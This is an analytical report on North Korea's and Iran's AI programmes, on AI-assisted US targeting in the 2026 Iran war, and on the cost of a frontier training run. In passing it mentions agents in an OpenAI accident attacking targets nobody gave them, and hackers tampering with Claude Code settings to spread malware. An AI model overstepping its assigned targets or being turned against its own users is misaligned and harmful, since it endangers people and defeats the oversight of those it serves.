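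The stolen money strengthens the North Korean state, whatever AI contributed to the thefts. United Nations experts estimated in 2024 that cyber theft and other illicit finance could be paying for about 40 percent of the country's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Whether the money could also pay for a frontier model depends largely on whether North Korea could get the chips.

### Account bans and offline models

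AI companies can close the accounts of hackers they identify. After Expel reported that HexagonalRodent had used Cursor's AI code editor, Cursor blocked the accounts and internet addresses involved. Microsoft has suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail email accounts that North Korean IT workers had created. A false job applicant who loses a working email address may have to start again with a new identity.

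A ban slows the hackers down, and the company can learn from its investigation what they were trying to do. But bans rarely keep them out for good, because these groups are practised at inventing identities and can use them to open new accounts. If the IT-worker operation has thousands of members, 3,000 suspensions may amount to no more than one account each. The company can also refuse harmful requests from customers it has not identified, but it has little reason to refuse a request for ordinary programming help.

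Hackers can also use AI through somebody else's account. In November 2026 Google described several break-ins at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe by a suspected North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reports that the group used its victims' own coding assistants to distribute malicious software. The attackers had tampered with the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, according to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026). Banning the account would punish the victim, so the defence has to come from the victim's own security and a safer design of the assistant.

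Offline models weaken bans much more. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, another North Korean group, had installed AI programs that ran on its own computers and sent no data to outside services. The group did this partly to evade monitoring, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI*. Genians thought Kimsuky was moving from using AI to write deceptive messages to using it to prepare attack tools. The group most likely downloaded an open-weight model.

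Such a model needs no account, and its developer can neither see the prompts nor withdraw the copy. Microsoft calls Kimsuky Emerald Sleet and ranked it as the least advanced of the eight groups. Genians and Microsoft may have seen different parts of its work, since a model running on a hacker's own machine leaves no record with a cloud company. If more groups do this, assessments based on what American companies can see will increasingly understate North Korea's use of AI. The hackers have to supply their own hardware, and open models lag somewhat behind the best closed ones, but these drawbacks may not matter much for writing a convincing job offer or correcting a faulty program.

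## Iran's AI programme under sanctions and war

Iran wants AI for much the same reasons as North Korea: to strengthen its armed forces, watch its own people and depend less on foreign technology. It publishes far more about its plans than North Korea does, and a war in 2026 tested some of its claims. The United States and Israel began bombing the country on 28 February, and a fragile ceasefire followed in early April.

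### A programme run from the top

In November 2021 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, said Iran should become one of the ten leading countries in AI. The government drew up a roadmap to get there by 2032. According to Recorded Future's *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025), the roadmap called for $8 billion of investment, 600,000 trained experts and an AI sector worth 12 percent of the economy.

In August 2024 Khamenei urged Iran to master AI in depth, and warned that a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, might one day regulate it. This is only one speech, but if other Iranian leaders share his view, talk of international limits could encourage Iran to develop AI faster, before the limits take effect.

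The Vice Presidency for Science, Technology and Knowledge-Based Economy, an office under the president, runs Iran's AI programme. Hossein Afshin, a professor of mechanical engineering at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, heads the office. In July 2024 the government opened a National AI Organization. The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which answers only to the Supreme Leader, first had to review 18,000 supporting documents for signs of Western influence. By March 2025 a semi-official news agency was suggesting that the government might dissolve the organisation. A national AI headquarters now meets regularly with ministers present, according to Mehr News Agency's *نائب رئيس الجمهورية للعلوم*.

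Iran's AI budget is small for its ambitions. Iranian reports put annual or initial funding at between $50 million and $100 million, although official conversions from the rial are unreliable. Recorded Future puts AI funding at about $1.2 billion for the United Arab Emirates and $2 billion for Saudi Arabia.

Sanctions make Iran's money buy less. Nvidia cannot sell its AI chips to Iranian companies, so buyers have paid three times the world price on grey markets (The National, 2025). Iranian companies also cannot use the large American cloud services. A 2021 Iranian study found that half of startup workers planned to emigrate. Recorded Future thinks tight government control further harms the AI programme, because startups depend on state funding and the best academics work on ministry projects.

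Iran's share of papers at international AI conferences fell from 1.9 percent in the years to 2014 to 0.5 percent since 2022, according to Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped*. The number of Iranian papers rose from 245 in 2014 to 355 in 2023, but the rest of the world's output grew much faster.

### The national platform and the models it runs

Afshin unveiled Iran's national AI platform in March 2025. Universities, companies and ministries can use its data centre and software to run AI models without connecting to a foreign service. Sharif University built it with the help of more than 100 professors and researchers. Western governments have sanctioned the university for its links to the defence ministry and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects Iran's ruling system and controls much of its missile arsenal. Hossein Asadi, who represents Sharif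 in the project, said the platform would keep working even if Iran lost its internet connection completely.

Many of the models on the platform are foreign, though officials present it as a national achievement. It hosts more than 20 language models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الهجمات تطاول أهم منصة للذكاء الاصطناعي في إيران... ماذا نعرف عنها؟*. All three are open-weight families. North Korea's chatbot may also be built on a foreign model, but that is only an inference.

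Al-Araby Al-Jadeed also reports that the project had developed more than 20 language models focused on Persian and specialised data by September 2025, but does not explain how. Most are probably adaptations of published models, since Iranian companies already adapt such models. Part AI, for example, has published Persian versions of Llama 3.1 and Google's older BERT model. In a December 2025 action plan, however, the government promises to support at least three base models built on domestic data, according to Tehran Times' *AI education to expand from schools to universities*.

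Iran's AI hardware is modest. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed puts its capacity before the war at about 10 petaflops, or 10 quadrillion operations a second, with plans for 300 to 400 petaflops in 2026. It doesn't give the numerical precision, so the pre-war figure could be equivalent to roughly ten of Nvidia's H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, or a few hundred at the 64-bit precision used to rank supercomputers. Frontier developers use tens of thousands of such chips or more.

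That was still enough to make the platform useful. In January 2026 Asadi said 50 to 60 organisations were using it and one to two million people reached it indirectly through services such as messaging apps. Many of the organisations had relied on foreign AI services until the government cut the international internet. Their arrival pushed the platform close to its limit.

### Recorded Future's two assessments

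The fullest outside accounts of what Iran does with AI come from Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence to businesses and governments. Its April 2025 report concluded that Iran very likely wanted AI for four security purposes: cyberattacks, influence operations, military and intelligence systems, and repression at home. The analysts used government statements, speeches, academic journals and news reports, along with disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft about Iranian users. They acknowledged that Iranian sources describe ambitions in much more detail than actual systems.

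The second report, Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), covers January to June 2026. It draws on other security companies' research, social media, Iranian military statements and investigations by activists. It concludes that AI sped up methods Iran already used without changing its strategy, and that Iran's resilience did not depend on the most advanced AI. Iran's largest military effects came from firing large numbers of cheap drones and missiles and from disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped.

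Recorded Future has a commercial interest in the threat appearing serious, and its 2026 report recommends the company's own platform as a defence. The report's main finding is less alarming than that interest would predict, which makes it more believable. Iran's survival shows that a state can withstand a war with the United States without frontier AI, but it does not show that having frontier AI would have made little difference to Iran.

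### Western chatbots in Iranian hacking

OpenAI reported in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with the IRGC, had used ChatGPT to prepare attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as waterworks and power plants. The group asked about default passwords, recently discovered flaws and ways to disguise code. Another Iranian group sought help with malware for Android phones. OpenAI judged that its models gave both groups only "limited, incremental capabilities" that they could have got from ordinary tools.

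Google found more than ten Iranian state-backed groups using its Gemini model. One was APT42, which works for the IRGC's intelligence organisation and used Gemini to write deceptive emails aimed at an American defence organisation. By February 2026 Google was reporting heavier use. APT42 was debugging malicious tools with Gemini, and it gave the model a target's biography and asked it to invent a persona the target would want to talk to.

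The Financial Times' *How Iran's military harnesses ChatGPT* (May 2026) adds interviews with people who defend against these groups. One analyst explained that it is hard for someone in Tehran to impersonate a Californian recruiter through a month of friendly messages, and that language models make it much easier. AI had "absolutely helped them raise their game", the analyst said. OpenAI told the newspaper that Iranian users mostly asked for research, translation and debugging, and that its models with safeguards offered them no novel cyber capabilities. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can save a hacker weeks of work without providing a new kind of attack.

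Some claims about the scale of AI use are hard to check. The United Arab Emirates said it faced more than half a million ChatGPT-assisted cyberattacks a day. That count probably includes many automated probes, and the Financial Times does not explain how officials established ChatGPT's role.

Security researchers usually infer AI use from the code. The security company Group-IB found emojis in the debugging messages of an Iranian group's malware and took them as a sign that a model had written parts of it. This is a reasonable clue but not proof, since programmers also use emojis. In a more concrete case, a group likely tied to Iran's intelligence ministry reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script that deleted databases in April 2026 at Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service.

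Hackers still need technical skill, even with AI. In January 2026 the security company HarfangLab studied an attack on Iranian human rights activists that used infected spreadsheets supposedly listing dead protesters. It thought the attackers had used AI tools to build the campaign quickly, and noticed similarities to a group aligned with the IRGC. But the parts fitted together badly, and AI had not made up for the attackers' lack of technical understanding.

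As with North Korea, company disclosures don't cover whatever Iran does offline. The Financial Times reports that Iran has built much of its AI infrastructure on open-source and locally designed models running on closed networks.

### Propaganda and surveillance

Recorded Future considers propaganda the area where AI has helped Iran most. Iran's earlier attempts were weak. OpenAI found that an Iranian network, Storm-2035, had used ChatGPT to write articles and comments about the 2024 American election, but these attracted little engagement. Microsoft reported a more dramatic case from December 2023, when Iranian hackers interrupted television streaming services in the United Arab Emirates with an AI-generated newsreader.

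During the 2026 war, a group called Explosive Media became widely known for videos that mocked President Trump with Lego characters. A representative said that AI let it make a two-minute video in about 24 hours. The group calls itself independent but told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. Iranian diplomats also posted AI-generated memes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation, counted nearly one billion views for their accounts in 50 days. The accounts received about 30 times as many likes as before the war. AI was not the only cause, since a war draws attention to a country's diplomats anyway, and view counts do not measure how many people changed their minds.

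Iran's use of AI against its own citizens began earlier. Leaked company records obtained by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories indicate that Iran has operated FindFace, a Russian facial recognition program, since August 2019. FindFace can use camera footage to map a person's contacts based on whom they meet. In December 2024, Iran's parliament sent the government a law that would require police to use cameras and AI to identify women who break the dress code, but the authorities postponed it.

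An Iranian cybersecurity researcher told Forbidden Stories that all the evidence pointed to the use of FindFace facial recognition software in the violent suppression of protests in January 2026. The investigation did not directly confirm this. Such software predates ChatGPT and does not require a frontier model, so slower progress at the frontier would not have protected the protesters from it.

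### Missiles, drones and ships

Iran's commanders have made much larger claims about weapons. In December 2025 Alireza Tangsiri, who led the IRGC's navy, said future naval missions would be impossible without intelligent and autonomous systems, according to *Iran Reorients Military Doctrine Toward AI, Unmanned Systems*, by the Iranian news agency IMNA. The article also quotes the chief of the armed forces and the commander of the ground forces on the importance of AI, and describes a doctrine centred on technology. Other officials have said the Abu Mahdi cruise missile uses AI to choose its route and evade radar.

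Such claims can become exaggerated when repeated. In August 2024 Tangsiri said that the 2,654 new systems his navy had received included some AI achievements. A state-run newspaper reported that the force had more than 2,600 "AI-enhanced" pieces of equipment.

The war was a partial test of Iran's claims about military AI. Recorded Future found no public examination of downed Iranian drones between 28 February and 1 June 2026 that identified AI components. Such components can survive a crash, as Ukrainian specialists showed in June 2025 when they took apart an Iranian-designed drone launched by Russia and found a small Nvidia AI computer connected to a thermal camera. In its wartime statements, the IRGC praised hypersonic weapons and large salvos but did not mention AI in its missiles, although it had advertised AI at a naval exercise three months earlier.

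An Iranian explosive boat hit the oil tanker MKD Vyom on 1 March. The attack was consistent with a remote-controlled or pre-programmed boat, and no one has confirmed that AI guided it.

The silence about AI does not prove that the weapons lacked it. Tangsiri, the main source of the earlier boasts, died in an Israeli strike on 26 March, and software may leave no trace in wreckage. Nicole Grajewski, an expert on Iran's military at Sciences Po in Paris, told the Financial Times that the consistent targeting of Iran's first salvos might indicate rudimentary AI in the planning. Careful planners using a target list prepared in peacetime could have produced the same pattern. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy thinks that the IRGC should be able to use AI guidance, but that it is unclear whether it has done so successfully in combat.

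The Financial Times analysed about 300 articles published in Iranian military journals over the past five years. They included studies of AI for electronic warfare, faster decisions in command centres, drone guidance and underwater targeting. These articles are better evidence of what Iran's officers want than of what their forces can do, because a published study may never lead to a working weapon.

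### War damage and recovery

In early April 2026, American and Israeli air strikes hit the Sharif University data centre that housed the core of the national platform. Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said the attackers had used a bunker-buster bomb and that "Iranian knowledge is not contained in concrete", according to Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*. The Financial Times reports severe damage to the data centre and to laboratories involved in AI research. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports no casualties.

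Iranian officials soon announced that the platform's core and software had survived and that they would redeploy it within days, partly on private companies' computers. This is plausible even if the building was destroyed, because engineers can copy software and model weights to another site in hours. Replacing the chips is harder because Iran pays triple for them, so it is unlikely to have reached the 300 to 400 petaflops it planned for 2026.

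The government itself did much of the damage to connectivity. Recorded Future counts 88 days of internet blackout from 8 January 2026, beginning during the protests. The blackout brought the platform new users but cut researchers off from foreign colleagues and code. Electricity supply may also be a problem. Iran International's *Iran’s military increasingly turns to ChatGPT and other AI tools* (2026) links to an analysis warning that war damage leaves Iran with few ways to avert a winter gas shortage, and Iran generates most of its electricity from gas. It is unclear how far this affects its data centres.

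The Vice Presidency showed the platform at an exhibition in Tehran beside seven AI assistants, including one for the president and others for taxation and two provincial governments, according to Tehran Times' *AI expo opens to showcase domestic capabilities, promote technology use in governance*. Most of the assistants were still in testing. The first ones help officials find laws and regulations, and later versions are supposed to analyse government data. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран намерен войти в десятку мировых лидеров в сфере ИИ* reports that Aref has said Iran could enter the world's top ten in AI before the current government's term ends, and that officials have approved another roadmap.

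Iran has kept working on AI after sanctions and bombing, which supports the claim that a hostile state will continue whatever others do. So far it has relied mainly on foreign models and worked on a scale far below the frontier.

Iran has a much larger scientific base than North Korea, with more than three million students and over 70,000 academics and researchers, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian, Portuguese sci-tech parks explore potential to develop ties*. It produced 355 AI conference papers in 2023 alone, while Hyuk Kim found 161 North Korean publications over seven years, although the two counts used different methods. Iran is also more open. Americans were the most frequent foreign co-authors of its AI research between 1978 and 2022, and the head of a Portuguese technology park recently visited Sharif. This openness brings in ideas, but it also gives talented Iranians contacts abroad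 who can help them leave. North Korea earns far more from theft. Recorded Future's accounts of Iranian hacking describe spying, sabotage and propaganda, but no theft close to the $2 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers stole in 2025. Iran instead earns money from oil, sold mostly to China, but its AI programme has to compete for that money with the rebuilding of its missiles and drones.

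## The United States' use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States has provided the clearest case so far of a government directing advanced AI against an enemy. When it and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers prepared their target lists with software that included Anthropic's Claude, a commercial frontier model. The officers set the goals, the software did much of the sorting and ranking, and people gave the orders to fire.

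American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 8 April, the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The April ceasefire did not settle the conflict. In late November, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and few oil tankers risked the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

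### How the Maven Smart System works

The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have computers search drone footage. Google worked on it at first but let its contract lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018, according to RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026).

Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence on one map. It has more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Image-recognition models then flag objects of interest, because there are far too many images for people to review. One analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from the satellite company Maxar, according to an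 estimate in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Commanders can ask the software for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. For each target, it proposes a unit to attack it, a route and a weapon. After the strike, it reviews the damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

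Accounts differ on whether Claude recommends targets. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) describes it as recommending what to hit and with what weapon. Anthropic has said that Claude helps with analysis and does not directly recommend targets, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). Analysis is hard to distinguish from recommendation if an officer asks Claude for a summary of the most important missile sites and then bombs them.

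Human analysts supply the intelligence, and lawyers and commanders review the proposed targets before crews launch anything. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom) and led the campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". It is less clear how carefully they can check each target. Stanley later said that Maven had helped American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, an average of about one every three minutes. Many officers work in parallel, so a given target may have received much more attention than that. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that there is very little time for review. Researchers also worry that automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, could turn human approval into a formality.

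### How much of the pace was due to AI

American officials give AI much of the credit. Stanley said in May that the campaign had "leveraged" Maven in striking 13,000 targets, according to Breaking Defense (2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. It cites a Reuters article from 20 March, almost three weeks before the White House announced a similar total, so the article probably supports only part of the claim.

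Words like "leveraged" and "supported" are also vague. They could describe a target that Maven found, ranked and matched with a weapon, or one that an officer looked up on its map. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said in late March that it was unclear how and how much the Americans were using Maven. In April the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and Al-Monitor (2026) could only assume that it had played a central role.

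Comparisons with earlier wars give very different figures. Experts cited by RTÉ said the first day was roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Tehran Times cites CSIS for a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The two figures can hardly measure the same thing, since American forces carried out about half as many strikes in the 2003 assault without Maven.

Maven may have reduced the staff needed for targeting far more than it increased the number of strikes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an army demonstration some years before the war in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The number of available aircraft and missiles still limits how many targets a force can hit, however fast it plans. Planners can also prepare much of the first day's target list in advance, so speed probably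 matters more later, when the enemy has moved and they need new targets. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor.

The speed of the strikes did not bring victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list. Feldstein thinks American leaders mistook the pace and scale of strikes for strategic success. This is some evidence against the idea that a lead in AI wins wars, because America's lead over Iran is far larger than any lead it has over China. But it is weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's version, because he had in mind superintelligent systems that invent new weapons, and Maven mostly speeds up the use of existing ones.

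### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities first gave death tolls ranging from 168 to 180. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab announced a final count of 156, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The dead included 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and most of the others were parents. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

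An Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) doubted the early death tolls, partly because local people spoke of dead boys at what the press called a girls' school. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, so the press was probably wrong to call it a girls' school.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but there is little doubt that it carried out the strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some personnel knew this within hours. Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab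 and in a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

The Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike was nearly complete months ago. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, so most of what is known about AI's part comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

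In their account, the error began in an American intelligence database that still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an IRGC compound, but satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In late February 2026 the old entry went into Maven with the other potential targets, and the school was among those Maven recommended for the first day.

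Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that finding such flaws is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Time was short because the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Hegseth had cut Centcom's civilian protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian protection teams reviewed the site.

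This makes AI a contributing cause at most. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), nothing reported so far shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely to blame than new technology. The later account partly supports this, since people had failed to correct the record and had trusted the software to do a check it was not doing. It is not publicly known whether Claude helped rank the school, or whether officers with more time would have noticed the mistake. Similar disasters happened long before AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

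After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. If so, the Pentagon could probably have had such a check earlier. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them. Early use of Maven in Somalia offers little reassurance either. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced AI there and saw no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the rise.

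The failure at Minab differed from the OpenAI accident in which agents attacked targets nobody had given them. As far as anyone has reported, Maven did what its users asked. A government can direct AI in this sense and still kill people it did not mean to kill, and one with worse intelligence or less legal review would probably do so more often.

### The developers' limits

Palantir and the Pentagon brought Claude into Maven in late 2024. The Pentagon later wanted the model to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 27 February, the day before the bombing began, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, which stops contractors from using its products in Pentagon work.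 He made the designation formal on 3 March.

Removing Claude took longer. In March the government had to acknowledge that it was still using the model in the war, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented this use, because human officers approved the strikes.

The Pentagon turned to Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In a sworn statement in June, Stanley credited xAI's Grok with greatly increased efficiency and cited the 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*. The government had a motive to stress Grok's importance, because it submitted the statement in a lawsuit to protect the power supply of an xAI data centre. In the published quotations, Stanley does not specify which 96 hours he meant, so it is hard to tell how much of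 the work Grok did and how much Claude did.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company's agreement with the Pentagon prohibits domestic mass surveillance and keeps humans responsible for the use of force. The terms he described resemble what Anthropic wanted, so the disagreement may have been partly about who enforces the limits. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A judge in California had found a parallel action against the company illegal. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, but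 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it.

One developer's refusal did not deprive the United States of frontier AI, because other developers were willing to supply it. If they had all refused together, the government would have had much more difficulty getting it, at least until it found a way to compel one of them.

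### The view from Tehran and Pyongyang

Iran sees the United States as the hostile state that directs powerful AI. Its envoy Gholamhossein Darzi made this case at the UN Security Council on 24 November, where he named Maven and Claude, said that AI increases the risk of escalation and civilian deaths, and called for the UN to govern military AI with all states taking part. In 2024, Khamenei had warned of a global body that might regulate AI. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since Darzi objected to selective arrangements and wants one in which Iran has a voice. But making a speech requires little of Iran, and limits on AI targeting would currently restrict the United States far more than Iran.

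Some Iranian experts concluded that AI will matter more in future wars. *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (The New Arab, 2026) quotes Ali Mahdi of Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran as saying that what people saw in March was "only the beginning". He also wants legal limits on such systems. Neither he nor Darzi said what Iran should build. The war suggested that inexpensive methods can work, since Iran had achieved most with cheap drones, missiles and the disruption of shipping.

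North Korea's likely conclusions from the war have to be inferred from its situation. Israeli missiles killed Khamenei on the first day, and North Korea already feared a strike on its own leadership. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so North Korea's leaders could easily conclude that their warheads protect them better than AI could. They might also become more interested in the automatic retaliation that Khang Vu warns about.

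### Programmes that predate the war

Iran and North Korea both had AI programmes before the war. Iran had set its top-ten goal in 2021, and the North Korean party congress that committed every service to AI opened nine days before the bombing of Iran began. North Korea's nuclear programme is decades older. Iran's naval commander called AI indispensable in December 2025, but that was six months after an earlier war with Israel and the United States, which may well have influenced him.

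These dates don't show whether the war sped up the programmes. Military budgets or weapons orders from before and after February 2026 would be better evidence than speeches. It would also be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of the bombing, because a government that has just lost its leader and much of its air defence has reasons to rearm regardless of what software was used to choose the targets.

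The security dilemma only partly describes Iran's position, because Iran has been attacked and no longer has to guess at American intentions. The concept better fits North Korea, which can see what Maven does but cannot know whether Washington plans to use it in Korea.

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who oversaw Maven's launch, feared that the United States was falling behind China in AI, according to RTÉ. His department built the system with China in mind and later used it against Iran, a much weaker country that now has one more reason to want such systems. A pause in training new frontier models would do little to remove that reason, because Maven would keep running on the models it already has.

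## What it would take North Korea or Iran to train a frontier model

Public figures allow a rough estimate of the chips, money and electricity a state would need to train its own frontier model, but not of the engineers. They suggest that North Korea and Iran are far from being able to train one, mainly because they don't have enough chips.

### The size of the run

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was the largest published estimate in September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), and Epoch still listed it as the largest a year later.

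Developers have probably trained bigger models since then, but there is no public estimate of the training compute for the closed models of 2026. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI can sometimes infer the compute from test scores, though these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which use extra compute while they answer.

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, is a convenient unit for the calculation. As of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used the H100 or its close relatives, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Developers often get about 40 percent of that in training, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.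 One chip therefore does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips is:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 146,000

The chips would cost about $4.4 billion at $30,000 each. To estimate power use, Epoch AI starts from 700 watts per chip, roughly doubles it to include switches and other equipment, and adds 20 percent for cooling and power conversion. That comes to 1.7 kilowatts per chip at peak and about 1.3 on average, so the whole cluster would draw about 250 megawatts (MW) at peak and 190 on average.

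Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, which implies a smaller cluster of about 102,500 chips. Each chip would then have to run at 57 percent of its peak speed, which is high for 16-bit training. Epoch warns that both its figures rely on vague public statements by xAI, so either could be wrong. A team training its first large model would probably use its chips less efficiently than xAI did, so 146,000 chips may well be too few for North Korea or Iran.

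The price is also on the low side. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the H100's price at release at $34,000, which would raise the total to $5 billion. Chip prices leave out servers, networks and buildings, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. Amazon and Anthropic's data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the cluster would cost $7.3 billion. The estimate is in line with *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the leading machines had more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars.

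A government could use fewer chips by training for longer. A year-long run would need about 40,000 chips, costing $1.2 billion at $30,000 each, but the model would be further out of date when it was finished.

The table applies the same assumptions to a smaller and a larger run. The last row is based on the assumption that the biggest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, which is Epoch's estimate of the trend since 2020.

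| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Cost of chips | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,100 | $0.2 billion | 10 MW |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 | $4.4 billion | 250 MW |
| Possible frontier run, late 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 million | $44 billion | 2,500 MW |

The largest run would cost less in practice, because developers would use newer and more efficient chips. Still, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although much of that went to serving customers. GPT-4-scale runs have become routine. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre could do more than 20 of them a month by December 2025.

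### Money, electricity and people

North Korea could perhaps find the money for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Its hackers' thefts in 2025 and from Binance may have brought in about $5.6 billion. But a sanctioned buyer has to pay more than normal. If North Korea paid triple, as Iranian buyers have, the chips would cost $13 billion, or roughly 40 percent of its estimated annual economic output. North Korea also needs the stolen money for its weapons programmes.

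Iran has a much larger economy than North Korea but spends little on AI. Its annual AI budget is $50 million to $100 million, and its National Development Fund agreed in January 2025 to provide $15.6 million for AI projects and another $100 million in loans, according to Recorded Future. At $100 million a year, Iran would need 44 years to buy the chips for a frontier model, even at the normal price. The government could spend far more if it valued a frontier model as highly as its missiles.

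Powering the cluster would strain North Korea's electricity supply but probably not rule out the project. South Korean estimates put the country's output at around 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of just under 3,000 MW. While running, the cluster would take about 7 percent of that in a country that already has frequent blackouts. A government that can reserve power for weapons factories could do the same for a data centre. Iran generated more than 350 terawatt-hours a year before the war, so the same cluster would need about half a percent of its output. But Iran's grid was already short of power when demand was high, and the war has made its gas supply less secure.

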